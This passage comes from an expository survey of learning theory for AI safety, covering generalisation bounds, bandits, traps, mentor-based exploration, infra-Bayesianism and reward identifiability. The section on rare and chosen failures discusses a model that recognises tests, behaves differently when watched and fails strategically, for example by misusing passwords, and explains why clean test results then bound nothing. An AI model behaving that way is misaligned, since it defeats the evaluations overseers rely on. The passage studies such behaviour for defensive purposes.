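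3. For any function f and any Q, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q ‖ P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. Taking f = 2m(L(h) − L̂(h))², dividing by 2m and taking the square root gives the bound.

For a network, we might choose a prior centred on the initial weights and a posterior centred on the trained weights, both with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every weight. The KL term is then the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². A KL of 5,000 nats means training moved the weights a distance of 100σ. In a network with a million weights, the noise typically has length 1,000σ. For a good bound, the training loss must therefore stay low on average under noise ten times larger than the change made by training. The number of weights does not appear in the KL formula, but the bound will be poor if small changes to the weights raise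 the loss sharply.

### Measuring a network by its file size

A compression bound uses a prior that favours rules with short descriptions. Suppose we fix a file format before seeing the data and can store the trained network in C bits. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a version in which ln(1/P(h)) is then at most C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C, and we substitute this into the first inequality above. To compute the bound, we train a network by any method, compress it, and measure the file size and the compressed network's training loss. The bound applies to a single deterministic network, so we don't need to draw weights at random.

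With 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, a gap of 16.6 percentage points allows a file of only about 490 bytes. Wilson cites a 2022 result that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights below 16.6 per cent with 95 per cent probability, so compression on roughly this scale is possible.

Unlike the bounds based on class size, a compression bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. Randomly assigning one of ten labels to each of 50,000 photographs produces about 166,000 bits of information, or 21 kilobytes. A file storing a network that reproduces all those labels usually cannot be much smaller, whatever its format. With a file that large, the bound on the error is above 100 per cent, which is appropriate because a network cannot generalise from random labels.

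### Bounds for language models

For a language model, the loss is usually the negative log-probability of the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers call a bound *non-vacuous* if it beats a trivial guarantee, such as the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. The earliest non-vacuous bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024), these bounds were vacuous for models with billions of parameters and required such severe compression that the compressed models wrote poor text. The paper instead treats each token as an example, which gives far more examples. Tokens within a document are not independent, so the proof uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. It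 compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the preceding text. Having more examples allows larger compressed models, and the method gives non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation increase parameters and training tokens together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. If storing the model takes 4 bits per parameter, C/m is always 4/20, and the simple compression bound gives a gap of about 0.26 times the range of the loss at every size. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, found that in larger models the loss varies less from token to token, and storing the parameters at low precision increases the loss less. Their inequality takes the variance into account, and the resulting bounds become tighter as models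 grow.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features a model uses, some 16,000 to 24,000, rather than by its parameters. Its results show how far a non-vacuous bound can be from the measured loss. All losses are in bits per token:

| Model | Calibration size | Measured loss | Bound | Equal-probability guessing |
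|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

A loss of 7.37 bits means GPT-2 Small typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 165. The better of its two bounds guarantees only about 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for random guessing.

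With few examples, whether the bound is useful depends on the prior. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a complexity term of 216 nats under a uniform prior, and with 100 examples the bound on the generalisation gap is above 1. If a prior that favours ordinary English reduces the term to 40 nats, the bound falls to about 0.46. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors of this kind to get non-vacuous bounds for optimised prompts. PAC-Bayes bounds also exist for learning from human preferences.

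Bounds on next-token loss constrain a model's conduct very little, because they apply only to the average loss over text from the training distribution. If a model behaves badly at one token in 10,000, the average changes by at most a ten-thousandth of the loss's range, which is far less than the gaps above.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the proportion of tasks a model solves, which is closer to what users care about. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. A model's answers are partly random, which complicates the proof, so they treat the random numbers used to generate each answer as an additional input. Each answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model.

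The method first trains a "teacher" by ordinary reinforcement learning, without requiring its changes to compress well. It then trains a "student" to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers, and rounds each one to one of five values. Only the change from the original model counts towards the file size. At 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. For the mathematics task, which had 456,285 problems, the reported penalty for file size implies that the change takes up only about 700 bytes.

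The result requires the new problems to come from the same distribution as the training problems. It also requires that the original model does not depend on the sampled problems, so the result no longer follows if the pre-training data contained those problems. It also does not distinguish between goals, since a policy of seeking the corner can compress well too and earn the mouse a high average reward in training.

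An ordinary test on fresh cases, like the inspection of the robot's rooms, certifies accuracy more precisely than a compression bound does. With 4,096 problems and the same 95 per cent confidence, a model's true accuracy is at most about 2 points below its score. The test works equally well on a model that does not compress. Compression bounds are more interesting as evidence about why training works, since they show that very little information can account for a large improvement.

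### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Wilson thinks this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. He shows that a polynomial of degree 150 can behave like the networks of Zhang and colleagues if its training penalises higher powers of x more heavily. The polynomial then fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise exactly. He calls this a *soft inductive bias*, meaning that the learner prefers simple solutions but excludes none.

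Wilson gives the same explanation for *double descent*, the pattern in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again as a model gains parameters. Once a model is large enough to fit all its data, he argues, extra parameters make simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings, so training finds them more easily. He also cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a setting happened to fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones, which suggests that the preference for simple solutions does not come mainly from the optimiser.

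Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Wilson's account uses "simplicity" in a different sense from the classical theorems. Those theorems concern the size of a class of rules, and they hold just as well for a small class of very complicated rules. Wilson's account needs individual rules to be simple, but a rule that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues concede that compression bounds apply to individual rules, but say the bounds are tight only when the rules that fit the data also compress well under the chosen prior, and whether they do depends on the learning problem.

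Wilson seems right about the mathematics. If the file format is fixed before training and the trained network fits in a small file with a low training loss, the bound follows without assuming that the world is simple. The bound's dependence on the format does not make it arbitrary, because choosing a convenient format after training would violate the theorem's conditions. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that this leaves much of the networks' success unexplained. The theorem does not show why networks trained on natural images and text compress so well. Wilson cites evidence that real data and neural networks share a bias towards short descriptions, and he calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian account of which solutions networks favour, is one attempt to explain such biases.

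Critics also complain that the bounds explain success afterwards and don't help anyone design a better system. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that designers do not use the classical bounds directly, because these bounds cover the worst case and are therefore loose. Wilson does draw a design rule from compression bounds, to combine a flexible model with a preference for short descriptions, but this advice is fairly general, and developers were already building very large networks before anyone had useful bounds for them. Zhu and colleagues provide a better counterexample, because they chose each stage of training to improve the bound. Without the stage in which the student imitates the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on average. But the student kept only 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, so a developer who wanted the most accurate model would still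 deploy the teacher, whose changes are far too large for a useful compression bound.

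## Learning by acting, and mistakes that cannot be undone

The bounds so far apply to learners that are given their examples, but an agent collects its own data. It learns about an option only by trying it, and a bad trial reduces its reward, so theorists measure how much reward the agent loses while learning as well as how good its final policy is.

### The price of exploration

The simplest model is the *multi-armed bandit*, which takes its name from the slot machine. On each of T rounds, a mouse presses one of K levers. Each lever pays random rewards from its own fixed distribution, and the mouse sees only the reward of the lever it pressed. If v* is the average reward of the best lever and rₜ is the reward in round t, the expected *cumulative regret* is

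Reg(T) = T · v* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

Regret is *sublinear* if Reg(T)/T approaches zero as T grows, which means that the mouse eventually does about as well per round as if it had known the best lever from the start. A mouse that tries each lever once and then stays with the one that gave the larger reward does not achieve this, because it has some fixed probability of settling on the worse lever and then losing a little, on average, in every later round.

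Good methods have regret of order √T. To see why, suppose the average rewards of two levers differ by Δ. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² presses, because chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Each press of the worse lever loses Δ on average, so the mouse loses about 1/Δ in total while finding out which lever is better. If Δ is below 1/√T, the mouse can't tell the levers apart within T rounds, but it loses at most TΔ, which is less than √T. The loss is largest at the boundary between these two cases, where Δ = 1/√T. With 10,000 rounds, that is a difference of 0.01 and a loss of about 100.

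The UCB (*upper confidence bound*) method comes close to this rate. The mouse always presses the lever with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the lever's average reward so far plus a bonus of 2√(ln T / n), where n is the number of times the mouse has pressed it. With T = 10,000, the bonus is 0.61 after 100 presses and 0.12 after 2,500. Either the chosen lever is good, or its estimate soon falls and the mouse switches to another.

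For rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, quotes an upper bound of 8√(KT ln T) + 3K on UCB's regret over T rounds with K levers. With two levers, the average regret per round is therefore at most about 0.34 over 10,000 rounds and 0.04 over a million. No method can do much better in general, since for every method there is some set of levers on which its regret is at least √(KT)/10.

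### Prediction against an adversary

In a bandit problem, each lever's payoff distribution stays fixed, but a harsher model assumes no fixed distribution. On each round an adversary picks an input, the learner answers yes or no, and the adversary reveals the correct answer. The adversary may choose any inputs and answers, as long as at least one rule in the hypothesis class fits all the answers it has given.

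The checklists from earlier, which use 20 features of a maze to predict whether the mouse will fail, can be learned even under these conditions. The learner starts with every feature ticked. Its only possible mistake is to predict a failure that doesn't happen, and after each mistake it unticks every feature that maze has. Each mistake unticks at least one feature, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, however many mazes it sees and in whatever order.

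The *Littlestone dimension* gives the corresponding number for any class of yes/no rules. It is defined using trees that have an input at each branching point, with one branch for "yes" and one for "no". The class shatters a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives all the answers on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree whose paths are all the same length, or infinity if there is no deepest one. An adversary can present the inputs along a path down this tree and declare every prediction wrong, which forces that many mistakes, and the best learner never makes more. The dimension is at least the VC dimension and at most log₂|H|. For the checklists, both bounds are 20, so the Littlestone dimension is also 20.

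For thresholds on the real line, the adversary can always ask about the midpoint of the interval that may still contain the threshold. It then says the learner's prediction is wrong, which leaves half the interval. The adversary can repeat this forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1. With only 1,024 possible thresholds, the adversary can force 10 mistakes but no more.

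In this model, the learner loses one point for a mistake, and the adversary then has the same options as if the learner had been right. For many agents, a mistake can also change what is possible afterwards.

### When one mistake leads to the next

*Behaviour cloning* uses recordings of an expert to train a policy to predict what the expert would do in each situation. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε = 0.001 per step in situations the expert visits, and a run has T = 100 steps. If the steps were independent, like sorting 100 separate photographs, we would expect 0.1 mistakes. But when the policy drives a car, one mistake can take it off the road, into a situation the expert never recorded. If every step after the first mistake is also bad, the expected number of bad steps is 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises it to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

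This is called *compounding error*. The classical bound on the loss is of order εT², which is 10 here. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic dependence on T can occur even in an environment with three states (recounted in Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

A method called DAgger reduces the loss by letting the policy in training control the run while the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The policy therefore gets examples of how to return to the road. Its loss is of order εT, or 0.1 in the example, where ε now measures errors in the situations the policy itself visits. This bound assumes the expert could recover from any single wrong action with only a small, fixed loss. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, the bound is quadratic in T again.

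Foster and colleagues found that the classical analysis is too pessimistic about cloning. The counting argument for the checklists shows why, if we treat each whole run as one example. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses among 2²⁰ such policies, one of which is the expert's. With 1,850 recorded runs, we can be 99 per cent confident that any policy that fits them all will depart from the expert in at most 1 per cent of new runs. This holds whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step is worth at most 1, the expected loss over 100 steps is at most 1. The classical argument treats the same 1 per cent as an error rate per step and multiplies it by T², which gives 100, the most a run can be worth.

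The earlier example is still correct, since a policy that errs independently on one step in a thousand can lose 4.9 steps in a hundred. The difference is in how low the error rate will be for a given number of recordings. A longer run gives more chances to detect a bad policy, as long as the same policy acts at every step. The extra factor of T returns if the learner must find a separate rule for each step, and it can also return if the expert's own actions are partly random.

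Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the share of total reward lost did not grow with the length of the run. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policy class, interactive correction can't improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss. They accept that interactive correction often helps in practice and conclude that the usual assumptions are too coarse to explain why. The counting argument depends on the assumption that some available policy matches the expert exactly. If none does, a copy may depart slightly from the expert in every run, and the argument gives no guarantee.

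### Two doors

Suppose a mouse stands in a hall with two doors that look the same. Behind one, it will find a piece of cheese on every round from then on. The other locks behind the mouse, and the room beyond never has any cheese. The good door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another.

Let p be the probability that the mouse opens the left door first at some point in the T rounds, and q the probability that it opens the right door first. Until it opens a door, it sees the same things in both worlds, so p and q are the same in both. If the left door is good, the mouse loses all T pieces of cheese if it opens the right door first or stays in the hall, where there is no cheese, so its regret is at least (1 − p)T. If the right door is good, its regret is at least (1 − q)T. These bounds add up to (2 − p − q)T, which is at least T because p + q can't exceed 1. So the regret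 is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds.

This argument applies to every learner, including one with unlimited computing power. The bad room is a *trap*, a situation in which no later behaviour can recover what the agent has lost. Prior information reduces the expected regret but does not make it sublinear in T unless the information is certain. A mouse with 99 per cent reliable information that the left door is good still has an expected regret of T/100.

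*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar example and describes how most theorists avoid the difficulty. Some assume there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either return the agent to the start after each one or ignore losses caused by mistakes in earlier episodes. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sufficiently general problems of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. That is acceptable in a simulator, but the designers of a spacecraft or surgical robot need some other source of information about which actions are fatal.

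### Asking an adviser

Kosoy proposes letting the agent hand over a decision to an adviser, who then acts on its behalf. In every situation, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least some small probability p of taking an action that is best in the long run. An adviser who chooses at random among the safe actions could qualify, so the agent can perform far better than its adviser.

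Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the policy that is best if that hypothesis is true.
2. Before acting, it checks whether the adviser would ever take the same action under every hypothesis still in play. If not, it delegates the decision and watches what the adviser does.
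3. It updates its beliefs after each round and discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

In the hall, the two hypotheses differ on which door the adviser would never open, so the mouse delegates the choice to the adviser. The mouse sees the adviser go left, which rules out the hypothesis that the left door is the trap, so it needs to delegate only once.

The theorem uses a discount factor γ, so the agent plans over a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Total regret grows as the ¾ power of this horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the ¼ power. Ignoring all other factors, a horizon of 100 million steps gives 100 delegations and a total regret of one million.

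The other factors are large, though. If regret is expressed as a share of the best possible total, Kosoy's bound for N hypotheses is a constant times

[N⁶ · ln N · (1/p + |A|) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^¼,

where |A| is the number of actions and τ reflects how costly a non-fatal mistake can be. Even if everything but N⁶ and 1 − γ were equal to 1, the bound would exceed 100 per cent until the horizon was longer than N⁶ steps. For 10 hypotheses this is a million steps, and for 1,000 it is 10¹⁸. The result shows that sublinear regret is possible with traps, but only for finite problems, and only if the adviser never makes a fatal mistake.

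### Being pessimistic about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also use a mentor, but protect the agent by changing how it plans. The agent has a large collection of world-models, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, say 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when the mentor might do much better than this policy's worst case, and it always defers if the policy's worst-case expected reward is zero.

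Let E be any event that has never happened. Their main safety theorem states that the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The proof considers a model that matches the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, both models fit the data equally well, so the ratio c of their probabilities never changes. If β is close enough to 1, the agent's set of models probably always includes this one. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

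Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even recognise it when it occurs. The collection of models only has to include the altered one. However, the agent must be extremely pessimistic. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the probability below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise w considerably.

The agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor picks heads or tails with equal probability, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. However, the theorem applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent also leaves every new kind of success to the mentor.

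Cohen and Hutter don't say how long any of this takes, and they explain that traps make regret bounds impossible for such a general class of worlds. They also acknowledge that the computation is intractable unless the collection of models is very simple. Their result covers almost any computable world, but only in the limit, while Kosoy's theorem gives rates for small, finite problems.

### A world that no hypothesis describes

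Both methods assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, which is unlikely for an agent in the real world. The agent must be able to compute with a hypothesis to use it, and the world contains far more than any computer inside it can simulate. The world may also contain other agents of the same kind. If two such agents, Alice and Bob, each have hypotheses that include a full simulation of the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

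In ordinary prediction, even when the true rule lies outside the hypothesis class, empirical risk minimisation still finds nearly the best rule in the class. The problem is harder for agents, because a model can predict almost everything an agent has seen and still be wrong about the result of an action the agent hasn't tried. This is why Kosoy, in her research agenda, looks for regret bounds that hold when the true world lies outside the hypothesis class.

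The approach she has developed for this purpose, *infra-Bayesianism*, allows a hypothesis to describe the world only in part. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis h gives a set of distributions, C(a), and leaves open which of them will apply. In the basic case, where these sets are closed and convex, its best worst-case value is

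V(h) = max over actions a of [min over P in C(a) of E_P(r)],

where E_P(r) is the expected reward under P.

Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls, and all we know is that between 40 and 60 are red. A bet that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red has a worst-case expected value of $40, and so does the same bet on black. Under any single probability distribution, the expected values of the two bets must add up to $100.

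Kosoy's bandit thesis applies this idea to repeated decisions. In one example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small city. The total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant on average, but the split between them changes unpredictably with the weather, the films and the traffic lights. A hypothesis specifies the total but not the split. The algorithm can learn the total, and its regret relative to the best worst-case value grows as √T over T decisions, up to logarithmic factors.

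The general theorem needs several geometric quantities, but a special case that the thesis quotes from O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband is short enough to state in full. An agent with K moves plays the same game T times against an opponent with M moves. For each pair of moves, the agent's reward has a fixed but unknown distribution between −1 and 1, and the opponent may use any strategy. After each round the agent sees the opponent's move and its own reward. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee, by choosing its moves at random with suitable probabilities, if it knew the average payoffs. There is an algorithm whose expected total reward falls short of T · V by at most

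4 · √(K · M · T · ln(2KMT²)) + 2.

When the agent and its opponent each have two moves and play a million rounds, the average shortfall is at most 0.044 per round. The agent only needs to learn the payoffs and can do so without a correct model of its opponent.

What the agent gives up is the stronger standard of comparison. Ordinary regret compares it with the best action in the actual world, but infra-Bayesian regret compares it only with what a true hypothesis guarantees. If the opponent plays badly, the agent can meet the bound and still miss most of the available reward. A class of very vague hypotheses makes the guarantee easy to meet and nearly worthless, because the worst case is then terrible whatever the agent does. The quality of the result therefore depends on having hypotheses that are specific enough to be useful and modest enough to be true. (Maximising the worst-case value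 also differs from minimising the largest regret over a set of environments, a training method for unfamiliar situations.)

In a bandit problem, past actions don't affect later rounds, so there are no traps. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the set-valued approach to a much broader class of decision problems. It defines a form of the *decision-estimation coefficient* to measure how difficult a problem is. Roughly, the coefficient is the regret that the learner can't avoid when an adversary chooses a mixture of models that the learner's data can barely distinguish from its current estimate. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always find a decision that either earns nearly the best reward or reveals which model is wrong.

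*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) returns to prediction against an adversary, but with hypotheses that allow several answers. For example, the laws of physics limit where a car can be a second from now but don't determine what the driver will do. The learner predicts a set of answers, which is correct if it contains what happens and nothing the true hypothesis forbids.

Learning is harder here because the learner can see when its set was too narrow but not when it was too wide. In the classical setting, the number of mistakes over T rounds either has a fixed limit or can grow in proportion to T. Here there is a third possibility, growth as √T, again up to logarithmic factors. Even a finite class can be much harder to learn. With 1,024 ordinary yes/no rules, a learner needs to make at most 10 mistakes, but Kosoy describes a class of 1,024 ambiguous hypotheses for which an adversary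 can force 1,023 mistakes.

### Can such results apply to real systems?

One objection is that the ideal agents in this literature can't run on any computer. The usual starting point is a learner that considers every computable world and prefers simple ones, but its predictions are uncomputable. Restricting it to fast programs makes it computable, but typically still far too slow. AISI accepts the objection and lists as an open problem finding a language of hypotheses, with a preference for short descriptions, in which an agent can find the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the description. Kosoy has proposed candidates, such as models built by combining small decision problems into larger ones. Efficient methods exist for problems with few states, but a realistic world has too many. For example, 100 objects with 10 possible states each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states.

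A second objection is that developers train neural networks, which do not keep a list of hypotheses and their probabilities. Kosoy thinks deep learning may already approximate the preference for simple, tractable hypotheses that her theory needs, but nobody has proved this. The objection does not weaken the two-door argument, which makes no assumption about how the learner works, so no advance in architecture will produce a network that safely explores every world unaided. It does limit the guarantees of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter, which apply only to their particular algorithms. For a trained network, those guarantees indicate at most which kinds of help would be worth building in, such as an adviser whom the system consults before it does anything new.

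### Rare failures and chosen failures

Suppose a developer tests an agent on 3,000 independent tasks and it passes them all. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of passing them all would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent at p ≈ 0.001. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering this bound to one failure in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

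Sublinear regret has the same weakness. A regret of √T over a million rounds is also 1,000, and the bound allows the agent to lose it in 1,000 separate failures. The bounds above also assume rewards between −1 and 1. If one disaster is as bad as losing a million ordinary rewards, the range must widen to include it, and the bound becomes about a million times larger. AISI notes that continued training during use gives only an average-case regret bound of this kind, and single errors can still occur.

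The harm an agent does depends on which tasks it fails, as well as how many. Suppose that one in every 1,000 tasks gives a coding agent access to passwords. Over a million tasks, an agent that fails at random on 0.1 per cent of them will on average fail 1,000 times, but only once on a task with passwords. An agent that misuses the passwords whenever it gets them, and otherwise works perfectly, has the same failure rate, but all 1,000 of its failures are on tasks with passwords. It also has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random tests, because the tests may not include a task with passwords.

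UK AISI makes this point about the guarantees it hopes to obtain for methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. These guarantees would typically promise success in all but a fraction ε of cases. Learning theory treats the failures as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently capable model might choose strategically when to fail. If it can also recognise a test and behave differently, the 3,000 clean results put no bound on how it behaves outside testing.

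Testing tasks in proportion to their danger rather than their frequency helps when the developer knows which tasks are dangerous. If 3,000 tests on sensitive tasks alone found no failures, the limit of 0.1 per cent would apply directly to those tasks. For dangers that nobody has listed, UK AISI suggests combining many outputs so that no single answer decides the outcome. It also proposes making a system choose at random among the acceptable solutions to a task, which would leave it less room to select one that serves another purpose. Combining outputs works only if the failures are not coordinated, and random choice requires a way to ensure that the system really randomises. AISI lists both as research problems.

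## What feedback can reveal about a goal

If every recorded maze has its cheese in the corner, even a million recordings of an expert mouse will not show whether the mouse wants the cheese or the corner. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited feedback of a given kind would single out the true objective. It is separate from sample complexity, because more recordings reduce errors due to chance but cannot distinguish two objectives that would produce the same recordings.

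### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. These are the reward functions under which, in every state, following the expert's policy brings at least as much expected reward as taking any other action once and then returning to that policy.

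These conditions exclude too few reward functions. In a task that never ends, if every step earns the same reward c, every policy has the value c/(1 − γ), so all behaviour is optimal, including the expert's. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that researchers often use this example to argue that IRL is ill-posed. Ng and Russell's algorithms look for a reward function under which the expert beats the alternatives by a wide margin. That rules out the constant reward, but the preference for a wide margin is an inductive bias and does not come from the expert's behaviour.

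Other alternatives are less obvious. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states in which the run ends. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal.

Suppose a mouse starts in a hall. It can go straight outside and collect a crumb worth 1, or enter a corridor, which earns nothing, and then go outside and collect a piece of cheese worth 2. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 5 for the hall, 10 for the corridor and 0 for outside.

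| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to outside (crumb) | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Hall to corridor | 0 | 0 + 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Corridor to outside (cheese) | 2 | 2 + 0 − 10 = −8 |

Under the original rewards, the crumb route is worth 1 and the cheese route 0.9 · 2 = 1.8. Under the shaped rewards, they are worth −4 and 4 − 0.9 · 8 = −3.2. Shaping lowers the value of both routes by 5, the potential of the hall, so the cheese route still leads by 0.8. The corridor's potential cancels out because the mouse gains it on entering and loses it on leaving. The shaped reward is positive for entering the corridor and negative for reaching the cheese, so it would be a mistake to read the shaped rewards as a list of the mouse's desires.

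The equivalence depends on the discount factor. If γ is 0.4, the original rewards favour the crumb, by 1 to 0.8, but the shaped rewards in the table still favour the corridor, by 0.8 to −4. An observer could therefore tell these two reward functions apart by watching a less patient mouse.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains for each common kind of feedback. They treat a source of feedback as a function f from reward functions to data. No amount of that data can distinguish two reward functions R₁ and R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Let g(R) be whatever the developers want to compute from the reward function, such as the set of optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies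 g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The table gives their main results for a fixed environment with finitely many states. "Noisy" means that people choose between runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with total reward as the score.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of an expert who makes mistakes at random, and costly ones less often | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
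| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of runs | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts of runs | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, much more |

Judges who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about a goal than judges who never do. Suppose a piece of cheese is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. A judge who never errs always prefers a feast to a single piece, whether the feast is worth 1.5 or 10. A Bradley–Terry judge, who errs less often as the difference in value grows, prefers the feast 62 per cent of the time if it is worth 1.5 and 99.99 per cent of the time if it is worth 10. The feast's exact value matters if the mouse can exchange its cheese for an even chance of a feast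 or nothing, because the gamble is worth 0.75 in the first case and 5 in the second. However, the extra information depends on people making mistakes at exactly the assumed rate.

If the developers only want an optimal policy for the same environment, most of the ambiguity in the table is harmless. The exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons, which cannot determine whether to take a gamble like the one above.

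A learned reward can fail badly in a different environment, though. Suppose a hatch leads to cheese half the time and to an empty room otherwise, with true rewards of 2 and 0. The expert's choices depend only on the average, which is 1, so rewards of −998 for the cheese and 1,000 for the empty room explain them equally well. In a building where the hatch always leads to the empty room, an agent with these rewards would go through it to get a reward of 1,000, although the true reward is 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the two environments, then for any number, some reward function fits the expert's policy perfectly and gives that action that expected reward in the new environment.

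The theorem requires a reward that can depend on the outcome of an action. If designers let the reward depend only on the state and the action, no single reward for opening the hatch is right in both buildings, since it should be 1 in the old one and 0 in the new one.

Demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts for a person in one task after another and receives a demonstration each time its behaviour surprises the person. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small. The agent does not need to identify the reward completely if the remaining candidate rewards imply the same behaviour in the tasks it meets.

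### One unknown constant for each prompt

As the Bradley–Terry formula showed, comparing responses to the same prompt cannot reveal an amount added to all their scores. If the model is right, that amount is all the comparisons leave open. Unlimited comparisons reveal the exact probability p that people prefer y to y′, and therefore the difference in score:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Suppose another reward function r′ gives the same probabilities. Then r′(x, y) − r′(x, y′) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) for every pair, which we can rearrange as

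r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = r′(x, y′) − r(x, y′).

The two functions therefore differ by the same amount for every response to a given prompt, so r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is an unknown number for each prompt. In Skalse and colleagues' theorem about complete runs, all starting states share a single unknown constant, because their judges also compare runs that start in different states.

The offset c(x) does not affect the optimal policy, even under the KL penalty, because that policy depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. The offset matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. A rule such as "send the answer only if it scores above 0" has no meaning, because responses that score 2 and 1 could equally well score −8 and −9. An assistant whose reply influences the user's next message also needs to know which conversations are better to be in. Comparisons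 between whole conversations reveal this, unlike comparisons between replies within each conversation.

How many judgements a learner needs to estimate the differences accurately is a separate question of sample complexity.

### When the model of the person is wrong

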